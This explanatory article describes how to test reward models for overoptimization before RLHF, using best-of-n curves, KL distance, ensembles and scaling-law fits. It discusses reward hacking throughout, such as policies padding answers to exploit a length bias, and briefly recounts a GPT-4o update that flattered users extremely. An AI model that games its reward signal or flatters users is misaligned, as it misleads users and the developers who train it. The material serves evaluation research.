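# Testing a reward model by optimizing against it before it is used in training

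## What does it mean to test a reward model by optimizing against it?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number that estimates how highly people would rate the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that makes a language model more useful to its users. People couldn't rate every response the language model writes during that stage, so the reward model does it. Its ratings contain errors, and training tends to magnify them because it makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the reward model overrates.

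Testing a reward model by optimizing against it means deliberately searching for responses that the model scores highly, using little compute, before the real training starts. The tester then gets a more trustworthy rating of the same responses from another source and checks how much the two ratings differ.

### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model has to learn to give the chosen response the higher score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

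P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that the annotator picks y₁. The chance is 73% if y₁ scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. The usual method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), is to take an existing language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number, and train the whole model to minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons.

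The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well, where C(x) is any constant that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and experimenters have to pick a zero point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial language model's average score was zero. Their experiments set the pattern for most later ones.

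### Optimizing against the scores

The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and the reference policy is the same model before any optimization. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model under test. The gold reward is the score treated as the truth, which can come from humans, a larger reward model, a judge model or an exact checker. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward. They trained their proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by this larger model.

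There are two standard ways to push the proxy reward up. Best-of-n draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, leaving the policy itself alone. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. It usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

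E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, commonly known as the KL distance:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], averaged over responses y that π writes

KL distance is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. If a policy produces only responses from a set that together make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, its KL distance from the reference policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Lambert points out that "distance" is a loose term here, since the quantity lacks the formal properties of one. Best-of-n moves the output by at most about log n nats, while reinforcement learning can move it much further. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same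 result, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the annotators compared only short answers, around 100 words, and mostly preferred the longer of the two because it left less out. The reward model learns that every extra hundred words is worth a point. In truth an answer improves up to 200 words, and everything after that is padding. With both scores set to zero at the reference policy's usual length, the numbers might run like this:

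| Typical answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words (reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 300 words | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 400 words | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of the same mechanism. They say that in other experiments they saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

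Past 200 words, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This regime is called overoptimization, and the KL distance at which the gold reward is highest is called the peak distance. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy has become better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, and that the problem is what the proxy reward measures.

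### A gap is not yet a fall

In the table, the gap is already half a point at 200 words, where the answers are best. So proxy and gold reward can diverge well before gold reward declines, and in some cases gold reward never declines.

Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy reward then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, every two-point gain in proxy reward brings a one-point gain in gold reward, however hard one optimizes. The gap between the two rewards keeps widening, but the policy keeps improving. A fall in gold reward therefore needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training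 data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true.

Recent measurements show that the gap between proxy and gold reward can grow large while gold reward hardly falls. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps of reinforcement learning, in four pairings of policy and reward model. They put all scores on a common scale and computed the share of the proxy gain that gold reward did not match, 1 − (gold gain ÷ proxy gain). By the end this share was between 41% and 66%, yet gold reward had dropped from its peak by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. In one run gold reward stopped rising at step 370 and stayed flat, while the unmatched share climbed from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Responses also grew longer. In one pairing the average went from 218 to 847 tokens (words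 or pieces of words), and by a correlational estimate that growth accounted for about 30% of the unmatched reward. Gold reward probably stayed flat partly because of the training settings. Wang and colleagues attribute the flat curve to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty gold reward did begin to fall.

Other shapes are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, gold reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter standard for failure, reserving the term "reward hacking" for a policy that ends up with less gold reward than the policy it started from. In the table, that happens only beyond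 300 words, 100 words after the peak.

A test that rejects a reward model at the first gap between its scores and actual quality will reject nearly all of them. Checking only whether actual quality falls is too lenient, because it will accept reward models under which half the apparent improvement isn't real.

### Exploitability is relative

Exploitability is how much more proxy reward than gold reward a search can gain, with both gains measured from the reference policy. Measuring from the reference policy removes the effect of the arbitrary zero point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) warns against reading raw gaps, using the example of a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus seven. The raw gap would be seven, but the two rewards would rank all responses identically, so optimizing the proxy could do no harm. Both rewards still need to be on a common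 scale before one is subtracted from the other.

Even then, the measured exploitability depends on the search used. Suppose the reference policy writes a 400-word answer once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-16 will find one on about one prompt in 600, and best-of-10,000 on nearly two prompts in three. Reinforcement learning can make such answers the norm. The reward model and its error are the same in each case, but the measured exploitability ranges from almost nothing to 4.5 points. It depends just as much on the gold reward. If that came from a judge that also overrated long answers, the test would find no gap.

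Whether a reward model is exploitable depends on which policies the search can reach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows this in theory, counting a proxy as safe only if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over the set of every possible policy, including all random mixtures of behaviour, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are also safe. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If each policy is a fixed choice of rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that counts only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. This standard is strict, and Skalse and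 colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how limited real optimization is.

A reward model has no single exploitability number, so a result is usable only if it is reported with the search method, the budget, the reference policy and the gold reward. The result is also a lower bound, because a better search might find a larger gap. Wahi notes that the gap an optimizer happens to find is not the largest one available to it.

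### Why test before training

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, but this misses a good deal. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, and within a task and size their accuracies differed by only about a percentage point. Yet on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Optimization leads the policy to unusual responses, and a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on unusual ones.

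The training run itself could reveal the errors, but that takes a lot of computing. Lambert reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. That run used automatic checkers as its source of reward, but training against a reward model requires the same kind of computing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports using about 700 processor-hours for an unusually large best-of-n test, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The policy in that test was more than twenty times smaller than Olmo 3, so the saving is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

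The damage may also go unnoticed for a long time. During training, developers watch the proxy reward and the KL distance, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that both can look normal while quality declines. Only a separate evaluation against gold reward shows the decline, and developers often skip it or run it only on the finished model. Sometimes the public notices first, as in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. Lambert quotes the model praising a user who claimed to be a god, and suggests that preference data that give too much weight to supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.

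Researchers have begun to study the separate question of whether a test can replace the run. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) asks whether one can tell how robust a proxy reward is without doing reinforcement learning. Its experiments show why this is needed. Policies overoptimized one type of reward model within 200 steps every time, even after fresh feedback had corrected it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of predicting what gain in human ratings a fixed proxy will produce when the policy stays close to its starting point.

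A solo test is any test that optimizes against one reward model alone before training uses it. There are three main kinds:

- A best-of-n test draws many responses from the reference policy and tracks the gold reward of the top-scoring one as n grows.
- A solo reinforcement learning run trains a policy, usually a small one or for a short time, against the reward model under test and nothing else.
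- An adversarial search looks directly for inputs that the reward model badly overrates, whether or not the reference policy would ever write them.

### Several reward models at once

Developers do not have to rely on one reward model. They can train several and combine the scores, in the hope that the members of such an ensemble make different mistakes. The formula that combines them is the aggregation rule. Coste and colleagues compared three. For k members with scores R₁ to Rₖ, the mean is

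R_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

It shrinks errors that the members make independently, but one member with a large enough error can still drag the average up. The minimum is more cautious:

R_min(x, y) = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

A bad response now gets a high score only if every member overrates it. The price is that one member's unfairly low score can sink a good response. The third rule takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, here the variance of the scores times a weight λ:

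R_pen(x, y) = R_mean(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(x, y) − R_mean(x, y))²

Eisenstein and colleagues use a close relative that subtracts the standard deviation.

The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores can distort the combined score of an ensemble. If one member scores every response to a prompt five points higher than the others do, the mean still ranks the responses correctly, but the minimum will almost never come from that member, and the variance will be high even if the members agree on how the responses compare. To reduce this problem, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

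The 400-word answer from earlier has a gold reward of −1.5. Suppose an ensemble has three members, and one was trained on enough long answers to give this one a low score. The scores are 3, 3 and −1. The mean is 1.7, still far too high, but the minimum is −1, and the penalized mean with λ = 0.5 is about −0.1. Now suppose that all three members were trained on the same short answers, and all give it a 3. Then the mean and the minimum are both 3, and the penalty is zero because the scores are identical. This is a shared error, the part of the error on a response that all members have in common, and it remains whether we use the mean, the minimum or the penalized mean. Testing the first member alone cannot show whether the error is shared, because that member gives the answer a 3 in both ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case of shared error, in which every member of their ensemble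 favourably rated a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user.

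## How is a best-of-n overoptimization curve measured?

Best-of-n is the simplest solo test, because the tester doesn't have to train anything. The result is a graph of proxy and gold reward against KL distance. The gold line on that graph is the overoptimization curve. The steps are:

1. Draw a pool of N responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model under test and with the gold reward.
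3. Shift both sets of scores so that the reference policy's average is zero, and put them on a common scale.
4. For every n up to N, compute the expected proxy and gold reward of the response with the highest proxy reward among n.
5. Convert each n into a KL distance and plot both rewards against it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the curve using 128 prompts and 8,192 responses to each. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated the responses, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They set zero at each prompt's average reward over all its responses, which is the expected reward of best-of-1.

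Step 3 makes the two lines comparable but doesn't change which responses are selected. Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so Gao and colleagues rescaled their scores after the experiments. Doubling every proxy score, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, moves the proxy line but not the gold line.

In step 2, the format in which the reward model receives a response can change the result. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) scored the same pool of answers, 256 for each of 500 mathematics problems, in several formats. When one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, received the question and the answer together, the share of correct winners showed no statistically reliable fall up to n = 256. When it received only the answer, that share peaked at n = 4 and then fell by six percentage points. The missing question can't fully explain the drop, which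 almost disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the normal chat layout. A tester should therefore use exactly the format that training will use.

### Reusing the pool for every n

The obvious way to do step 4 wastes most of the responses. To estimate the average gold reward for best-of-1,000, one could draw 1,000 responses, record the gold reward of the one the reward model scores highest, and repeat this a hundred times. That takes 100,000 responses per prompt and yields only one point on the curve.

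Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a better method. They wanted to predict how people would rate the best-of-n answers of a model that searched the web. Their method is to take every possible set of n responses from the pool and average the gold rewards of the winners. Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the N responses by proxy reward, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). The response of rank i wins a set if it belongs to the set and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. That happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for one prompt is therefore

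gold(n) = Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gᵢ, summed from i = n to N

where gᵢ is the gold reward of the response of rank i. The same weights applied to the proxy scores give the proxy line. The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many pools it averages out to the true value. The last step is to average over prompts. If several responses have the same proxy reward, each gets the average gold reward of the tied group, as in the calculations of Gui and colleagues.

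Take the made-up reward model from earlier, which awards a point for every extra hundred words, and a pool of four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
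| 300 words | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

Four answers make six pairs. The 300-word answer wins all three pairs that include it, the 200-word answer wins two, the 100-word answer wins one, and the 50-word answer wins none. For n = 2, the expected gold reward is therefore (1/6)(0) + (2/6)(0.5) + (3/6)(0), or about 0.17. Even four answers produce a small overoptimization curve: as n goes from 1 to 4, the expected proxy reward rises from 0.63 to 1.33, 1.75 and 2, while the expected gold reward rises from 0.06 to 0.17, then falls to 0.13 and 0.

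The last column of the table also shows a weakness of the method. The top-ranked response always has weight n/N, so as n approaches N the estimate depends increasingly on one response per prompt. With 128 prompts, the right-hand end of the curve is then an average of 128 gold scores. If the winners' gains have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, that average has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 prompts. The curve will look smooth even where it is inaccurate, because neighbouring points are calculated from nearly all the same responses.

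The tester can also use the weights to save money when gold scores are expensive. At n = 1,000 in a pool of 12,600, the 63 top-ranked responses carry more than 99% of the weight, so the tester could get gold scores for only those. Estimating the curve at small n would then need only a modest random sample.

### From n to KL distance

The horizontal axis needs no measurement at all, because a formula gives the KL distance of best-of-n:

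KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, replace each response's proxy reward with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses to that prompt, written as a number from 0 to 1. A single response from the reference policy is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so u has density 1. The best of n responses lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n changes how often each percentile comes up and nothing else. The KL distance is therefore the average, over winners, of the log of the ratio between the two densities:

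KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

For the best of n, E[log u] = ∫ log u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the result intuitively. Best-of-n is roughly like keeping only the top 1/n of responses, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log n nats. The best of n sometimes falls below the top 1/n, so its KL divergence is lower, by about one nat for large n.

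The derivation assumes that each individual response has negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound, though many experimenters have treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the reward favours 1. As n grows, best-of-n soon outputs 1 almost every time, and the KL distance can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64.

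The error depends on how likely the pool is to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is nearly exact for long, open-ended answers, where any particular wording is extremely unlikely. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20. They propose an estimator that also uses ε, the probability that the reference policy assigns to the winning response. The estimate stays close to the formula while nε is small and levels off at log(1/ε) once nε is large.

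Beirami and colleagues note that published comparisons based on the formula have been unfavourable to best-of-n, since it reached its rewards at a smaller KL distance than the graphs indicated. The same error can lead someone who uses the curve to choose a safe KL limit for training to set the limit too high. If many of the prompts have short answers, gold reward will appear to peak at a larger KL distance than it really does.

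### The price of each further nat

| n | KL distance (nats) | Rarity of the median winner among the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 | top 1 in 93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | top 1 in 1,400 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | top 1 in 12,000 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | top 1 in 18,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | top 1 in 87,000 |

For large n the distance is about log n − 1, so each further nat takes e ≈ 2.7 times as many responses. Gao and colleagues worked out the shape of their best-of-n curves from data up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000, which took sixty times as many responses to add about four nats. Reaching 15 nats would take about 9 million responses per prompt, and 20 nats about 1.3 billion. OpenAI therefore describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization.

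Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 responses per prompt because of the computing time required. Generating and scoring the responses took 700 processor-hours, at about five responses per second on each processor, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy limited to 256 tokens per answer. At the same rate, 60,000 responses to each of the 1,000 prompts would have taken about 3,400 processor-hours. Aouad and colleagues reduced the computation by using fewer prompts. Their 128 pools contain about a million responses, a twelfth as many as in Coste and colleagues' test. The curve still reaches 8 nats, but its sampling error is larger at the right-hand end.

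However, a pool only has to be built once, because the responses and their gold scores don't depend on the reward model under test. Each new reward model just has to score the same text. Coste and colleagues released their pool, which has 12,600 responses to each prompt. Khalaf and colleagues used it to test new reward models trained on four amounts of data, with and without label errors, and from four random starting points each. They needed no new responses or gold scores. Once every member of an ensemble has scored the pool, the tester can also try any aggregation rule with simple arithmetic.

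### Tilting the same pool

Training with a KL penalty doesn't pick winners from batches of n. It aims for the policy with the best balance of proxy reward and KL distance at a given penalty strength β, and mathematicians know exactly what that policy looks like:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is exponential tilting. It leaves every response possible but makes high-scoring ones more probable, by a factor of e for every β points of proxy reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every response the model could write. A large pool gives an approximation. Aouad and colleagues assigned each of the N responses in a pool the weight

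wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The expected gold reward is then Σ wᵢgᵢ, and the KL distance, measured on the pool, is Σ wᵢ log(N·wᵢ). Lowering β in steps produces a second curve from scores the tester already has. In the four-answer pool, β = 1 gives the answers weights of 5%, 9%, 23% and 63%, from shortest to longest. The expected gold reward is 0.10 and the KL distance is 0.39 nats.

Soft best-of-n turns the same idea into a way of choosing a response. It draws n responses and picks one at random with these weights, instead of always taking the top one. As β approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows it becomes the reference policy. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proved how fast it approaches the exactly tilted policy. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL distance between the two is at most

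(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β)), where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2

With 8,192 responses, the bound is a negligible 0.004 nats at β = 0.2, 0.67 nats at β = 0.1, and thousands of nats at β = 0.05. A pool can therefore imitate training with a strong KL penalty very well, but the bound doesn't guarantee this when the penalty is weak. The KL distance measured on the pool also can't exceed log N, or 9 nats for 8,192 responses, which it reaches when all the weight is on one response.

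Unlike best-of-n, tilting uses the sizes of the proxy scores as well as their order. If a reward model gives a few responses enormous scores, tilting puts nearly all the weight on them, even when β is fairly large. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same reward model, although Aouad and colleagues found much the same overall pattern with both. Khalaf and colleagues used gold scores to choose the strength of the tilt, which let them reach the peak gold reward without going past it. When a proxy conflicted with gold reward throughout, the best setting was no tilt.

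Tilting imitates the ideal result of training, restricted to responses in the pool. A real reinforcement learning run may fall short of that ideal and may produce responses outside the pool.

### Rare responses and hidden failures

Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the initial policy. Even at n = 12,500, it finds a response that the policy writes once in a million tries on only about 1.2% of prompts, so errors on such responses barely affect the gold curve. Sampling settings can narrow the search further. Coste and colleagues generated their pool with top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step excludes the least likely tokens, roughly the last tenth of the probability, so no response that needs one of those tokens could enter the pool. They turned top-p off for reinforcement learning, which could therefore reach responses that the best-of-n test had excluded.

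A curve that is still rising at the largest n the pool allows may fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues showed this in simulations where the proxy reward was a bounded gold reward plus random noise. They used several versions of Student's t noise, which produces occasional extreme values. With all of them, gold reward must eventually fall back to the reference policy's average as n grows. With the more extreme versions, the decline had begun by n = 512, but with the mildest, gold reward was still rising at that point. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

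Averaging over prompts can hide failures that are well within the pool's range. If best-of-n gains one point of gold reward on nine prompts out of ten and loses three points on the tenth, the curve shows an average gain of 0.6. Gui and colleagues found similarly concentrated failures when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was less often correct than the average response. All six were on the same task, a set of short programming problems. For one of these reward models, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was six percentage points lower by n = 32. For three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, it fell from the start, by between 8 and 17 points. A single curve averaged over all five tasks could have hidden these failures.

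The pool already contains the scores needed to find such failures. The tester can draw a separate curve for each kind of task and count the prompts on which the winner's gold reward is below the average for that prompt.

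## At what KL distance do proxy and gold reward part?

Proxy and gold reward start to diverge as soon as optimization begins, because the reward model makes some errors even on the reference policy's own responses, and selection favours those errors. A tester can locate the peak distance, the KL distance at which gold reward stops rising, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. Most attempts to predict it build on two formulas that Gao and colleagues published in 2022.

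### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters that answered a broad range of written instructions. Their gold model scored pairs of the policy's responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10% for validation. Human labels would have been too expensive because the experiment needed many reward models and precise averages.

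The curves turned out to be simple when drawn against the square root of the KL distance. With d = √KL, gold reward follows

gold(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

gold(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Here a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the growing errors reduce it. Both values differ between reward models and between the two methods. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

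The square root has a theoretical basis. If the reward model were perfect and the reference policy's rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain at KL distance K would be σ√(2K), which grows linearly with d. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this as a special case of a more general result. For other reward distributions with similarly thin tails, the square root gives only an upper limit on the gain.

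Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The extrapolation was modest, however, because d increased only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises roughly in proportion to d but bends slightly.

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. As the number of parameters grew, b fell, and both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, though, one value of a fitted every size, so small and large reward models differed only in b.

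More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, though they describe their evidence for this as weak. If they are right, a tester could estimate robustness from the validation loss and skip the optimization.

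Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they produce a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on a summarization task, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. The win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, generally rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With weak penalties, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

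Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-n formula, did about as well as the first formula. The rise and later fall as √KL increases therefore seems fairly general, but measurements like these can't show which formula is right, and the choice matters a great deal for extrapolation.

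### Finding the peak

The peak is where the slope of the gold curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so

d = a/(2b), KL = a²/(4b²), and the gain at the peak is a²/(4b)

Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which a caption in Gao and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives as the maximum gold score. Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the d of the peak and four times its KL distance.

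For reinforcement learning, the slope of ad − bd·log d is a − b·log d − b, so

d = exp(a/b − 1), KL = exp(2a/b − 2), and the gain at the peak is b·d

Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and suppose that the proxy reward rises in a straight line at the same initial rate, so that it equals d:

| KL distance (nats) | d | n needed | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
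| 4 | 2 | 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gold reward peaks at a KL distance of 4 nats and falls back to its starting value by 16 nats. A best-of-n test would need too many samples to reach that far.

The table also shows how much of the proxy gain is false before gold reward starts to fall. Under these formulas, the share of the proxy gain that gold reward doesn't match is bd/a, which is one half at the gold reward peak for any a and b. In practice, proxy reward usually rises faster than gold reward from the start, which makes this share larger. A developer who stops at the peak should therefore expect about half of the measured improvement, or less, to be real.

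The top of the curve is also very flat. Best-of-6 already achieves three quarters of the maximum gain. Gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum from about 2.4 to 6 nats (n = 29 to about n = 1,080), so a little sampling noise can move the measured peak a long way. For the same reason, stopping early loses little gold reward.

Small errors in the fit shift the predicted peak much more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Raising a/b by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, moves the peak from 403 to 898 nats for reinforcement learning, but only from 4 to 4.8 nats for best-of-n.

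### Why gold reward turns down

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification of its causes by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. The highest-scoring response is partly good and partly lucky.
- Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization leads to responses unlike those in the training data, where a learned rule no longer holds.
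- Causal Goodhart happens when the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial Goodhart happens when the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the gold curve's shallower initial slope, compared with the proxy curve's, as an effect of regressional Goodhart, and attributes b mostly to extremal Goodhart. It describes its policies as too weak for adversarial behaviour and warns that the formulas might fail for stronger ones, a warning that is more relevant now than it was in 2022.

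Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline by itself. As described earlier, independent, normally distributed noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it keeps rising. The tilted policy from the previous section, which gives each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β), shows why this holds more widely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write its gold gain as a covariance between the gold reward and these weights. Differentiating the average gold reward with respect to 1/β gives

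rate of change of gold reward = Cov(proxy reward, gold reward), over the responses the tilted policy writes

Gold reward peaks when its covariance with proxy reward, measured over the responses the policy now writes, falls to zero. If the proxy's error is independent of gold reward, this covariance equals the variance of gold reward, which can't be negative, so gold reward can't fall. Gold reward can fall only if the error depends on it, or if extreme errors are so common that the average of exp(r/β) is infinite and the tilted policy doesn't exist.

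*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that proxy and gold reward can part at a KL distance close to zero if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, some policies this close to the reference policy earn arbitrarily high proxy reward, while their gold reward is no better than the reference policy's.

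Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The reward model then overrates about one in a billion of the reference policy's responses by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such a response once in 1,000 tries, and behaves like the reference policy in the other 999, gains about 1.5 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 1.5 points from error alone would require about 1.1 nats.

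*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

Actual reward models don't seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. Scores are only indirect evidence about errors, and samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-billion responses. Still, based on these results, Kwa and colleagues attributed the decline that Gao and colleagues found to errors that depend on quality.

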